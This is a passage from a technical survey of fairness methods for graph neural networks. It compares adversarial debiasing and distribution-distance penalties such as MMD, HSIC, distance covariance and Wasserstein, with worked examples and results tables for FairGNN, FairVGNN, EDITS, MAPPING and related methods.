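The adversary reduced the gap by about a fifth without reducing accuracy. Spectral normalisation then nearly halved the variation between runs, though with ten runs per model that improvement is of borderline statistical significance. It changed the average gap by half a point, which is within the noise.

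Wang, Khalili and Zhang attribute the variation between identical runs to the adversarial game alone, but some of it must have another source. The model in the first row had no adversary, yet its gap varied more than that of any other model except the one with the other normalisation.

The choice of stopping point mattered more than the normalisation. Keeping the fairest epoch with an accuracy above 40%, instead of the last epoch, reduced the plain adversary's gap from 8.42 to 6.07 points and the normalised version's from 7.92 to 5.32. The data split had no validation set, so these epochs were presumably chosen by their test results, which makes the lower figures optimistic.

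## Adversaries inside graph neural networks when few sensitive attributes are known

An adversary can learn to recognise the sensitive attribute s only from nodes whose s is known, and in many networks few people disclose it. Dai and Wang designed FairGNN for this situation, citing a report that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public. In their main test on Pokec-z, the training data included the region of only 200 of the 67,797 users, about 0.3%, and the working field of 500.

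### How FairGNN works

FairGNN trains three networks:

- The classifier is a GNN that computes the embeddings h, followed by a linear layer that predicts the label as ŷ = σ(h · w).
- The estimator is a separate GCN that guesses s for nodes that have not disclosed it. Below, ŝ means the disclosed value where there is one and the estimator's guess everywhere else.
- The adversary is a linear classifier that predicts ŝ from h.

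The full objective is

min (classifier, estimator)  max (adversary)  L_task + L_est + λ_cov · |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)| + λ_adv · V

L_task is the classifier's loss on the known labels, and L_est is the estimator's loss on the known attributes. V is the adversary's score from the previous section, computed with ŝ in place of s. Dai and Wang write the last term with a minus sign, which gives the same game if that term is the adversary's loss, −V.

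The estimator trains alone first, then all three networks train together. The two GNNs share no weights, because a shared encoder would have to keep information about s for the estimator while the adversarial term trained it to remove that information. As written, the objective also rewards the estimator for estimates of s that make the classifier look fair. An implementation can prevent this by blocking the gradients of the last two terms from reaching the estimator.

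### The covariance penalty

Dai and Wang added the covariance term because adversarial training is unstable. The term needs no trained opponent:

Cov(ŝ, ŷ) = E[ (ŝ − E[ŝ]) · (ŷ − E[ŷ]) ]

If ŝ is binary and a share p of the nodes has ŝ = 1, this equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' average predictions. The penalty is therefore a rescaled demographic parity gap, computed from predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. For the ten loan applicants in the first section, whose predictions were 0 or 1, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

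A model can have zero covariance and still treat groups unequally. Suppose everyone in group 0 gets a probability of 0.6, while half of group 1 gets 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the penalty is zero. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the model approves all of group 0 and only half of group 1, a ΔDP of 50 percentage points. Dai and Wang prove only that zero covariance is necessary for parity.

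### Parity from noisy guesses

Training against wrong guesses of s might seem to protect the wrong groups. Dai and Wang prove that it can still produce parity for the true groups if two conditions hold:

1. Given the true attribute, the guess and the embedding are independent: p(ŝ, h | s) = p(ŝ | s) · p(h | s).
2. The guesses carry some information: p(s = 1 | ŝ = 1) ≠ p(s = 1 | ŝ = 0).

The theorem then says that if the adversarial game reaches its global minimum, the predictions satisfy demographic parity with respect to the true s.

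For example, suppose that 80% of the nodes guessed to be in group 1 really belong there, as do 30% of those guessed to be in group 0. Let p₁ and p₀ be the embedding distributions of the true groups. By the first condition, the embeddings of the guessed groups are mixtures of these two. At the minimum the mixtures are equal:

0.8 · p₁ + 0.2 · p₀ = 0.3 · p₁ + 0.7 · p₀

Subtracting gives 0.5 · p₁ = 0.5 · p₀, so the true groups also have identical embeddings.

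If training stops short of the minimum, the same calculation puts the gap between the guessed groups at 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 times the true gap, so a measured ΔDP of 1 point means a true ΔDP of 2 points. With a less accurate estimator, the same measured gap would mean a larger true gap.

Dai and Wang justify the first condition by noting that the estimator and the classifier share no parameters. This doesn't establish the condition, because both networks compute their outputs from the same features and links. The estimator is likely to guess the wrong region for a user whose friends mostly live in the other one, and those friends also shape the user's embedding.

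In the next example, the first condition does not hold. The estimator assigns each of 100 users to the region where most of the user's friends live, and is right for 80 of them.

| True region | Guessed region | Users | Positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Both guessed regions have 20 positive predictions among 50 users, so the measured gap is zero and an adversary given only the predictions can do no better than chance. But 60% of the users truly in region 1 get a positive prediction, compared with 20% of those in region 0. This 40-point gap is the largest that such an estimator could measure as zero.

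Dependence between the guess and the embedding can also be harmless. If the embeddings contained no information about region beyond what the guess contains, hiding the guess would hide the region too. The risk arises when the classifier's inputs contain information about s that the estimator misses.

The theorem also assumes the best possible adversary, but FairGNN's adversary is linear. A linear adversary can do no better than chance once the groups have the same mean embedding, even if their embeddings differ in other ways. The proof therefore does not cover the model Dai and Wang trained, and the evidence for that model is experimental.

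### Results and ablation

Dai and Wang measured the gaps on test users whose true attributes they knew, so the estimator's errors could not make the results look better than they were. The figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over five runs, with a GCN as the classifier.

| Graph | Model | Accuracy | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-z | FairGNN | 70.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
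| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.5 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Pokec-n | FairGNN | 70.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| NBA | GCN | 71.2 | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| NBA | FairGNN | 71.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

On Pokec-z, FairGNN cut ΔDP by about 90% while losing 0.2 points of accuracy. It also easily beat the MLP, which ignores the graph and had an accuracy of 65.3% and a ΔDP of 3.8. The NBA gaps are less precise because the test set has only about 50 overseas players, so changing the prediction for one of them moves ΔDP by about 2 points.

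Dai and Wang also compared FairGNN with older adversarial methods. On Pokec-z, Edwards and Storkey's method reached 65.4% accuracy with a ΔDP of 2.8, and Bose and Hamilton's reached 65.9% with a ΔDP of 3.1. Neither used a GNN, and both were about as accurate as the plain MLP. FairGNN is therefore probably more accurate because of its encoder, not because its debiasing reduces accuracy less.

In an ablation on Pokec-z, Dai and Wang removed one part of FairGNN at a time and retuned the weights. Removing either the adversary or the covariance term left ΔDP well below the GCN's but well above the full model's. Removing the estimator, so that only the 200 disclosed regions were available, also raised ΔDP sharply. Replacing the GCN estimator with an MLP lowered the AUC of the guesses from 0.80 to 0.69 but raised ΔDP only slightly.

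### How much of the effect comes from the adversary

FairGNN combines an adversary with a covariance penalty, so its results do not isolate the adversary's effect. In the reported GCN version, the covariance penalty has a coefficient λ_cov of 100 and the adversarial loss has a coefficient λ_adv of 1. In a second version, built on a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, λ_cov is 2 and λ_adv is 0.1.

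The ratio of 100 to 1 overstates the imbalance because covariances are small. On Pokec-z, p(1 − p) is about 0.23, so a 10-point difference in average predictions gives a covariance of 0.023 and a weighted penalty of 2.3. The adversarial term can vary by at most 1.39, so the two are similar in size early in training.

Near the solution, however, V becomes almost flat, as the previous section showed, while the absolute value in the covariance term keeps the same slope down to zero. The covariance term therefore probably accounts for most of the last few points of reduction in ΔDP. It acts only on predictions, so any reduction in leakage beyond what the predictions require has to come from the adversary, but Dai and Wang did not measure leakage.

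The covariance term also did better in their tests of different weights. Raising λ_cov steadily lowered ΔDP. Raising λ_adv lowered it at first, but ΔDP eventually rose again, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising the classifier against a strong adversarial term. Accuracy fell quickly when the weights became too large.

### Masking features with an adversary

FairVGNN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses an adversary to learn a mask that controls which feature columns the encoder receives. Message passing changes which columns correlate with the sensitive attribute s, so FairVGNN learns the mask from the final embeddings instead of the raw data. Unlike FairGNN, it needs s for the training nodes and does not estimate missing values.

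A generator learns the probability of keeping each column. In every round it draws several random masks, and the encoder computes embeddings from each masked version of the data. The choice to keep or drop a column has no gradient, so Wang and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which adds random noise to the scores for both options and turns them into a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the scores.

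The discriminator learns to predict s from the embeddings in the usual way, but the generator does not simply minimise V. With m as the mask and a(h) as the discriminator's output, its loss is

E[ (a(h) − 0.5)² ] + α · ‖m − 1‖²

The α term discourages dropping columns unnecessarily. The squared term pushes the discriminator's output towards 0.5, so swapping the two groups' embeddings to fool an outdated discriminator does not lower this term, because outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 are equally far from 0.5. An overconfident discriminator remains a problem, because at an output of 0.999 the slope of the loss with respect to the discriminator's final score is only about 0.001.

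FairVGNN also clamps the encoder's first-layer weights. If the generator keeps column j with probability pⱼ, every weight on that column must satisfy |Wᵢⱼ| ≤ ε · pⱼ. With ε = 0.1, a column kept 90% of the time can have weights up to 0.09, and one kept 20% of the time only up to 0.02. Wang and colleagues prove that this clamping bounds the distance between the groups' mean embeddings after one layer. The bound includes the factor 2χ − 1, where χ is sensitive homophily. Averaging shrank the gap by the same factor in the first section's example. As in that example, a probe may still predict the sensitive attribute when the means are close.

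With a GCN encoder, Wang and colleagues report these results, in percentages or points:

| Graph | Model | AUC | Accuracy | F1 | ΔDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 74.1 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 35.2 |
| German | FairVGNN | 72.4 | 70.2 | 82.1 | 1.7 |
| Credit | GCN | 73.9 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 12.9 |
| Credit | FairVGNN | 71.3 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 5.0 |
| Bail | GCN | 87.1 | 84.6 | 79.0 | 7.4 |
| Bail | FairVGNN | 85.7 | 84.7 | 79.1 | 6.5 |

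A model that approved everyone would get almost the same excellent scores on German. About 70% of the clients are good risks, so approving all of them gives an accuracy of 70%, an F1 of 82.4% and a ΔDP of zero. Credit has the same problem, since about 78% of its card holders do not default and predicting that nobody will default gives an accuracy of 78% and an F1 of about 87.6%. FairVGNN's accuracy on Credit rose while its AUC fell, which suggests that the model moved towards this constant prediction. An AUC above 70 means that the scores still rank people, so a different cutoff could bring the disparity back.

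On Bail, where constant predictions cannot explain the scores, ΔDP fell by less than a point. The Credit result also varied greatly, with a mean ΔDP of 5.0 points and a standard deviation of 5.2. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, attribute the unstable training of such models partly to uncertainty in the generated masks.

### When attributes are not missing at random

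Dai and Wang chose at random which users' attributes to reveal. Real users decide for themselves, and those who withhold an attribute may differ from those who disclose it. Lina and Silva (2026), in *Fair Graph Machine Learning Under Adversarial Missingness Processes*, give an example with a small network of credit applicants, some of unknown gender. Assigning each of these applicants the most common gender among their neighbours gives a ΔDP of 9 points, while the least favourable assignment gives 47. If the second assignment is the true one, a model debiased with the first appears fair but remains unfair.

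Lina and Silva created such cases by hiding s for the nodes with the fewest links, where GNN predictions tend to be least accurate. When less than half of the attributes were known, a GCN's predictions of s consistently understated its correlation with the label. The discrepancy reached 433% on NBA with 20% of the attributes known.

Better Fair than Sorry (BFtS) changes the estimator's objective. FairGNN trains its estimator to guess accurately, while BFtS trains it to minimise L_est − β · V, so it fits the known attributes while producing guesses that the discriminator can easily predict from the embeddings. The classifier then has to hide the least favourable plausible version of s. When guesses are close to random, the guessed groups have nearly the same embeddings, so V is already close to its minimum and the classifier gets no useful signal. BFtS also prevents this failure.

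Lina and Silva prove that the classifier minimises the worst-case ΔDP over the estimator's possible assignments of the sensitive attribute s. Their proof treats the estimator as if it only maximised bias, leaving out the L_est term that it also minimises in training. That term is essential because without it the estimator could put everyone with a positive prediction in one group and everyone else in the other, and only constant predictions would be fair under that assignment. The guarantee also helps the true groups only if the estimator can produce the true assignment.

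BFtS improves modestly on FairGNN. With 30% of the attributes known, ΔDP on Pokec-z was 12.1 points for a GCN, 5.2 for FairGNN and 4.1 for BFtS, while F1 was 0.70 for FairGNN and 0.71 for BFtS. BFtS had a lower ΔDP than FairGNN by 0.1 points on NBA, the smallest difference, and by 3.0 on German, the largest. Lina and Silva tuned all methods for utility, which may have led them to choose weak fairness weights. BFtS was also faster, taking 942 seconds on Pokec-z against 1,357 for FairGNN, because it does not train a separate estimator first.

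BFtS can run without any known sensitive attributes. The estimator then learns from the task labels, on the assumption that people with unfavourable outcomes belong to the disadvantaged group. Compared with runs where 30% of the attributes were known, ΔDP was only a point worse on Pokec-z, at 5.1, but on German it rose from 2.7 to 6.4.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *fairGNN-WOD*, consider this use of the labels an ethical problem because it amounts to inferring an applicant's race from a bank's decision. Their method infers s from the features and links, and penalises dependence between its internal representation and the labels. It then splits each embedding into parts, uses a discriminator to find the parts that reveal the inferred attribute, and applies a learned mask and a covariance penalty to them. The encoder is not trained against the discriminator. On Pokec-n, ΔDP was 2.8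 points, compared with 8.4 for a GCN, and AUC was about 69 for both. Removing the covariance penalty made fairness much worse and barely changed utility, which supports the view that this penalty can account for much of the fairness improvement in FairGNN as well.

### Recent methods that keep the adversary

Most methods still assume s is known for every node, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*. Fair-ICD and FairSNR, two recent methods that combine a discriminator with a causal technique, make this assumption.

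Fair-ICD, the method in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, first builds an altered graph with more mixed neighbourhoods. Where a link joins two users from the same region, it replaces the neighbour with a similar user from the other region. On Pokec-n, where users have an average of 16.5 neighbours, this raised the average number in the other region from 0.73 to 8.13. An MLP then learns to predict the average features of a user's altered neighbourhood from the user's own features. The GNN receives these predictions along with the original features, and a discriminator acts on the GNN's final embeddings.

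With a GCN, Fair-ICD lowered ΔDP on Pokec-n from 3.75 points to 0.67, and accuracy changed from 68.6% to 69.1%, which is within noise. With two other encoders, ΔDP fell from 3.7 to 1.4 and from 3.1 to 1.2. Pokec-n was the only graph tested. The adversary's contribution is unknown because no experiment removed it, and the row that supposedly shows the altered neighbourhoods alone repeats the full method's scores.

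FairSNR, presented in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does have such an ablation. Its encoder has two opponents: a discriminator that predicts s, attached through a gradient reversal layer, and a network that shifts each embedding by at least a set distance. The classifier should predict the right label from the original embedding (sufficiency) and a different one from the shifted embedding (necessity), while the second network is trained to keep the two predictions the same. The paper describes this inconsistently, as the formula penalises agreement between the two predictions but a diagram's caption describes making them more alike.

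| Graph | AUC, GCN | AUC, FairSNR | ΔDP, GCN | ΔDP, FairSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 75.4 | 76.2 | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| Pokec-n | 74.9 | 77.3 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| German | 73.5 | 66.2 | 33.8 | 0.6 |
| Credit | 73.8 | 68.3 | 12.5 | 1.7 |

On the two Pokec graphs, FairSNR nearly eliminated ΔDP and slightly raised AUC. On German, AUC fell by more than 7 points, and the F1 of 82.4% matches the score from approving every client.

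In the ablation, removing the discriminator generally harmed fairness less than removing the necessity and sufficiency terms. This is surprising because those terms do not contain s, and a feature that predicts the label only through its correlation with s could satisfy them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the terms remove spurious correlations, including many that involve s. The complete model still gave the best balance of F1 and ΔDP, so the discriminator, whose default weight is only 0.01, did help.

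## Penalties on the distance between groups' embeddings

FairGNN's covariance term compares only the groups' average predictions. Other divergence penalties compare whole distributions of embeddings, so they can replace the discriminator as the dependence term D. This removes the risk that the discriminator becomes outdated or that the two networks start cycling. However, the choice of formula matters more, because each formula responds strongly to some differences between groups and weakly, or not at all, to others.

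### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the alternative that Edwards and Storkey mentioned in 2015, compares how similar nodes are within groups and between them. Similarity comes from a kernel, a function k that equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between two embeddings and σ is the kernel's width. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, who build MMD into the message-passing step itself, start from this sample formula:

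MMD² = (1/n₀²) Σ k(hᵢ, hⱼ) + (1/n₁²) Σ k(hᵢ, hⱼ) − (2/(n₀n₁)) Σ k(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The first sum runs over all pairs in group 0, including each node paired with itself. The second does the same for group 1, and the third covers all pairs with one node from each group.

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers and σ = 1, so k = exp(−d²/2). Similarity is 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2. If group 0 has embeddings {0, 1} and group 1 has {1, 2}, the average similarity is 0.803 within each group and 0.587 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 ≈ 0.43.

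Now let the groups be {−1, 1} and {−2, 2}. Both have a mean of 0, so a penalty on the difference in means is zero, and a linear adversary with the usual log loss learns nothing. But a probe that tests whether an embedding is more than 1.5 from zero classifies every node correctly. The average similarities are 0.568 and 0.500 within the groups and 0.309 between them, so MMD² is about 0.45.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, because the kernel belongs to a class called characteristic kernels. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) states the general result. An equivalent definition, which appears in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), shows how close MMD is to an adversary:

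MMD = max over f of E[ f(h) | s = 0 ] − E[ f(h) | s = 1 ]

The maximum is over a set of smooth functions that the kernel defines. Up to scale, the best f is a node's average similarity to group 0 minus its average similarity to group 1, so it can be computed directly, whereas adversarial training has to search for its best discriminator.

### Several groups and continuous attributes

MMD compares two groups at a time. Five regions would need ten separate comparisons, and an attribute such as age in years has no groups at all unless someone chooses cutoffs. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between h and s directly:

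HSIC = tr(K_h H K_s H) / (n − 1)²

K_h holds the kernel similarity between every pair of embeddings, and K_s holds the similarity between the same nodes' attribute values. H subtracts the row and column averages, and tr sums the diagonal. HSIC is large when nodes with similar attributes also tend to have similar embeddings. If both kernels are characteristic, the true HSIC is zero only when the embeddings and attribute values are independent (*FairSplit*, 2026).

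When s is a group label, *FairSplit* encodes it with one column per group and applies a linear kernel, so K_s is 1 for two nodes in the same group and 0 otherwise. With two groups of shares p and 1 − p, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD² in a large sample. The factor on MMD² is 0.125 for an even split but only 0.016 for a 90/10 split, so the same fairness weight λ penalizes a given MMD² almost eight times less on the uneven graph. With more groups, HSIC weights each group's deviation from the overall average by the square of the group's share. A region with 2% of the users gets a weight of 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for one with half of them.

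The kernel on the embeddings also matters. If it is linear too, HSIC becomes a sum of squared covariances, which is zero for groups with embeddings {−1, 1} and {−2, 2} because both have mean zero. *FairSplit* trains with a Gaussian kernel but proves its results for the linear one, so its theory covers only differences in means.

*Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to penalise dependence between predictions and sensitive attributes in models without a graph. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) applies HSIC in a graph recommender that learns two vectors per user. One encodes the user's sensitive information, and the penalty reduces the other's dependence on it.

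Distance covariance serves the same purpose without a kernel width. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2008), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced it together with distance correlation, its normalised form. Ordinary correlation can be zero for dependent variables, but distance correlation is zero only under independence. The calculation, also set out in *Brownian distance covariance* (2010), has three steps:

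1. Compute the distance between every pair of embeddings, and between the same nodes' attribute values.
2. In each of the two tables, subtract the row and column averages and add back the overall average.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and average the products. The result is the squared distance covariance, V².

For both pairs of groups above, V² is 0.125. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) showed that distance covariance is HSIC with a kernel built from distances, so the two penalties are more alike than their formulas look.

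*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) uses distance covariance for both discrete and continuous attributes. A second version measures dependence separately within each true label, which suits equal opportunity better than demographic parity. This version weights each label by the fourth power of its frequency, so positive nodes get 97% of the weight if they make up 70% of the nodes, but only 3% if they make up 30%. In the latter case, the penalty does little to reduce ΔEO, which is measured only on positive nodes.

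### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that one group's embeddings would have to move to match the other's. When the embeddings are single numbers and the groups are the same size, it can be computed by sorting both groups and pairing their values in order. Moving {0, 1} to {1, 2} shifts each value by 1, as does moving {−1, 1} to {−2, 2}, so the distance is 1 in both cases. The distance is never smaller than the difference between the groups' means.

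| Measure | {0, 1} and {1, 2} | {−1, 1} and {−2, 2} |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1 | 0 |
| MMD² (σ = 1) | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Squared distance covariance | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 |
| Correct guesses by the best probe | 75% | 100% |

The three measures just above the probe's score respond to both pairs, but none reflects the difference in leakage. They measure how far apart the groups are, but a probe's accuracy depends on how much the groups overlap.

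Like MMD, the Wasserstein distance compares two distributions, so it does not extend naturally to continuous attributes. It also becomes computationally demanding when embeddings have more than one dimension, because they can no longer be sorted. A common approximation, the Sinkhorn divergence, adds a smoothing term to the matching problem so that a program can solve it by repeatedly rescaling a table of pairwise distances.

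Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented an early graph method of this kind in *Fair Graph Auto-Encoder for Unbiased Graph Representations with Wasserstein Distance*. They trained a graph autoencoder, which learns embeddings by reconstructing its input, with a Wasserstein penalty approximated by the Sinkhorn divergence. They aimed for fairness between groups and between similar individuals, and tested the embeddings on node classification with two graphs.

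### Cost and sampling

MMD, HSIC and distance covariance all compare every node with every other, so the time and memory they need grow with the square of the number of nodes. Pokec-z has 67,797 users, so a table of all pairs has 4.6 billion entries and takes up about 18 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Most implementations therefore compute the penalty on a sample. With 500 nodes from each group, the table has only a million entries.

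Sampling makes the estimated distance less precise. *B-tests* (2013) compares the full MMD with versions that need less computation, including one that runs in linear time by averaging over separate pairs of observations. Another version splits the data into blocks, computes the full MMD within each and averages the results. It detected differences far better than the linear-time version with little extra computation. Training on batches is similar, except that the encoder changes between batches. These estimates also assume independent observations, but neighbouring nodes in a GNN share much of the information in their embeddings, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of nodes.

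Small groups cause a further problem. Suppose both groups have exactly the same distribution, and two randomly chosen nodes have an average similarity of κ. Because the formula includes self-pairs, it still gives an expected MMD² of

(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · (1 − κ)

With κ = 0.5, this residue is 0.002 for 500 nodes per group, but 0.05 for 10 nodes in one group and 990 in the other. The encoder can lower it only by making all embeddings more alike, which harms task performance without improving fairness. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy and can be negative, even though a squared distance cannot. For the two toy examples, the unbiased formula gives 0.04 and −0.48 instead of 0.43 and 0.45.

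Estimating the Wasserstein distance takes even more data. With n nodes and d-dimensional embeddings, its sampling error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), so halving the error in 16 dimensions could take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many nodes. MMD's sampling error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the dimension.

### Kernel width, fading gradients and scale

The width σ determines which differences an MMD penalty responds to:

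| Kernel width σ | MMD² for {0, 1} and {1, 2} | MMD² for {−1, 1} and {−2, 2} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0006 |

With a very narrow kernel, nodes count as similar only if their embeddings are identical, so small movements of the embeddings barely change the penalty. With a very large width σ, MMD² is close to the squared difference in means divided by σ², so the penalty is close to zero for groups with equal means, even if their distributions differ in other ways. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of observations. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) reports earlier findings that support this rule for statistical tests. But the embeddings move during training, so a width chosen at the start can soon be wrong.

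The gradient also fades when groups lie far apart. Zhu and colleagues derive a gradient in which the attraction between two nodes from different groups is proportional to their kernel similarity. If each group sits at a single point and σ = 1, the slope of MMD² with respect to the distance between them is 1.2 at distance 1, 0.07 at distance 3 and 0.00004 at distance 5. The gradient from an overly strong discriminator fades in a similar way. Adding up kernels of several widths helps because the wide ones still have a slope at long range. The Wasserstein distance has a slope of 1 at every distance, so it is the kind of softer measure Arjovsky and Bottou wanted. However, it is sensitive to outliers. In a group of 100, moving one node by 1,000 units can change the distance by 10.

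When their settings stay fixed, all of these penalties also share another weakness: shrinking the embeddings lowers them without removing group information. If all of group 0 is at position 0 and all of group 1 at position 1, multiplying every embedding by 0.01 lowers the Wasserstein distance from 1 to 0.01 and MMD² from 0.79 to 0.0001. Yet a probe still identifies every node's group, the best discriminator's score stays the same, and the task classifier can undo the change by multiplying its weights by 100. Developers can prevent this by normalising the embeddings, updating σ as they shrink, or using distance correlation, which does not depend on scale.

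### EDITS and the return of the trained opponent

The Wasserstein distance also has a definition as a maximum:

W = max over f of E[ f(h) | s = 0 ] − E[ f(h) | s = 1 ]

Here f can be any function whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Unlike for MMD, there is no general formula for the best f. A neural network, called a critic, is often trained to approximate it, which effectively makes the penalty an adversarial method.

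Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *EDITS*, use such critics to edit the data before anyone trains a GNN on it. For each feature column, EDITS compares the groups' values before propagation and after each of several rounds of it. Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the critics to increase the difference between the groups, then clip their weights to the range from −c to c.
2. Update a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature column, so that the difference shrinks but the features stay close to the originals.
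3. Update the adjacency matrix in the same way.

Afterwards, EDITS deletes the columns with the lowest weights and adds or removes the links whose entries changed most.

Training a critic reintroduces the problems of the inner optimisation. Each round updates the critics only once, and an undertrained critic underestimates the distance. Clipping limits the slope of f, but not to exactly 1, so the critic estimates the distance multiplied by an unknown constant that depends on c. The critics are also single-layer networks, and if that layer is linear, each critic responds only to differences between the groups' mean embeddings.

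Measuring the distance separately for each column can also miss differences that appear only when columns are combined. Suppose two yes-or-no features always match in group 0 and always differ in group 1, and each is "yes" half the time in both groups. The distance is then zero on both columns, but the two together reveal the group with certainty. This is a counterexample to Dong and colleagues' argument that a distance of zero on every column would leave no clue to distinguish the groups.

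The results with a GCN show how loosely the distance and the prediction gap are related. AUC is in percent and ΔDP in percentage points:

| Graph | Fall in feature distance | Fall in distance after propagation | ΔDP, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 23% | 10% | 5.7 → 2.7 | 67.8 → 67.4 |
| Pokec-n | 22% | 14% | 3.4 → 0.9 | 63.2 → 61.8 |
| German | 62% | 66% | 43.1 → 2.0 | 74.5 → 71.0 |
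| Credit | 77% | 47% | 12.9 → 9.1 | 73.6 → 70.2 |
| Bail | 59% | 53% | 7.9 → 5.4 | 86.9 → 86.0 |

On Pokec-z, small reductions in the distance between groups' embeddings halved ΔDP. On Credit, much larger reductions in distance lowered ΔDP by only 29% and lowered AUC by 3.5 points. On German, the F1 was 82.4%, the same as from approving every client. In an ablation on two real and two synthetic graphs, editing only the links reduced ΔDP more than editing only the features.

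EDITS also stores an entry for every possible link. *FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025) leaves EDITS out of its experiments on both Pokec graphs because the GPU ran out of memory.

### MAPPING: distance covariance with an adversary

Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, also clean the data first, but they use distance covariance, partly so that one penalty can cover several sensitive attributes. MAPPING is a hybrid method with four steps:

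1. Delete feature columns with a very high distance correlation with s, along with those that are strongly related to s and contribute little to predicting the label.
2. Learn a weight for each remaining column. The loss combines the change to the features, a sparsity term, the distance covariance between features and s, and an adversary that predicts s.
3. Train a one-layer GCN to predict the labels with a learned weight for each link, and penalise the distance covariance between its predictions and s.
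4. Delete the links whose weights fall below a threshold.

A GNN then trains on the cleaned graph with an ordinary task loss. With a GCN, averaged over ten runs, the results in percentages or points were:

| Graph | AUC, GCN | AUC, EDITS | AUC, MAPPING | ΔDP, GCN | ΔDP, EDITS | ΔDP, MAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74.3 | 67.6 | 70.9 | 31.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Bail | 91.1 | 87.4 | 93.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
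| Credit | 73.3 | 68.6 | 73.3 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 1.4 |

On Bail, MAPPING improved both fairness and AUC, which Song and Palanisamy attribute to removing uninformative features and noisy links. FairGNN did poorly in the same experiments, with a ΔDP of 24.4 on German and 12.3 on Credit. But it was given only 200 sensitive attributes and fixed fairness weights, whereas MAPPING takes the full list of attributes.

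The weights suggest that the penalty accounted for nearly all of the debiasing on German. Step 2 multiplies the squared distance covariance, V², by 35,000 and the adversary's loss by 0.02. The adversarial term therefore changes by only about 0.014 as the discriminator goes from perfect predictions to chance, and the penalty exceeds that whenever V² is above 0.0000004. On Bail and Credit, the adversary's weight was 100, so it could have had a real effect there.

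The ablation, which used only German, does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the adversary, because removing step 2 removed both. With a GCN, this raised ΔDP from 4.5 to 16.8 points and AUC from 70.9 to 72.7. With a graph isomorphism network, it raised ΔDP only from 2.2 to 3.5. Omitting the work on links (steps 3 and 4) raised the GCN's ΔDP to just 5.9, so on this graph most of the reduction in ΔDP came from the work on features. Pruning links also made little difference to how accurately an attacker could infer the sensitive attribute, partly because MAPPING removed few of them.

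Song and Palanisamy then treated gender and age as sensitive at the same time, without retuning. The GCN's ΔDP on German fell from 36.2 to 9.3 for gender and from 28.6 to 4.9 for age, while AUC fell from 74.4 to 73.2. A joint penalty can also detect dependence that the averaged adversarial losses miss. If the features revealed only whether someone was either a young woman or an older man, predictions of gender alone or age alone could be no better than chance, but the distance covariance with both attributes together would still be above zero.

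Computing this penalty takes quadratic time, but ten complete runs on the German dataset, which has a thousand nodes, took under 150 seconds. FairGNN and the method of Agarwal and colleagues took about 1.2 to 9 times as long as MAPPING. When both variables are single numbers, such as a predicted score and a binary attribute, a faster algorithm computes distance covariance in O(n log n) time.

### FnRGNN: matching the distribution of numeric predictions

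FnRGNN applies distance penalties to regression, where the model predicts a number, such as a basketball player's minutes per game. Its loss is

L = prediction error + λ_MMD · MMD(embeddings) + λ_dist · (Sinkhorn + moments)

The Sinkhorn term compares the groups' full distributions of predictions, and the moment term adds the differences in their means and variances. Each prediction is a single number, so sorting the predictions would give the exact Wasserstein distance with less computation. Park and Lim compute the penalties on 500 sampled nodes per group. The NBA dataset has only 403 players in total, so its samples must be smaller or contain repeats.

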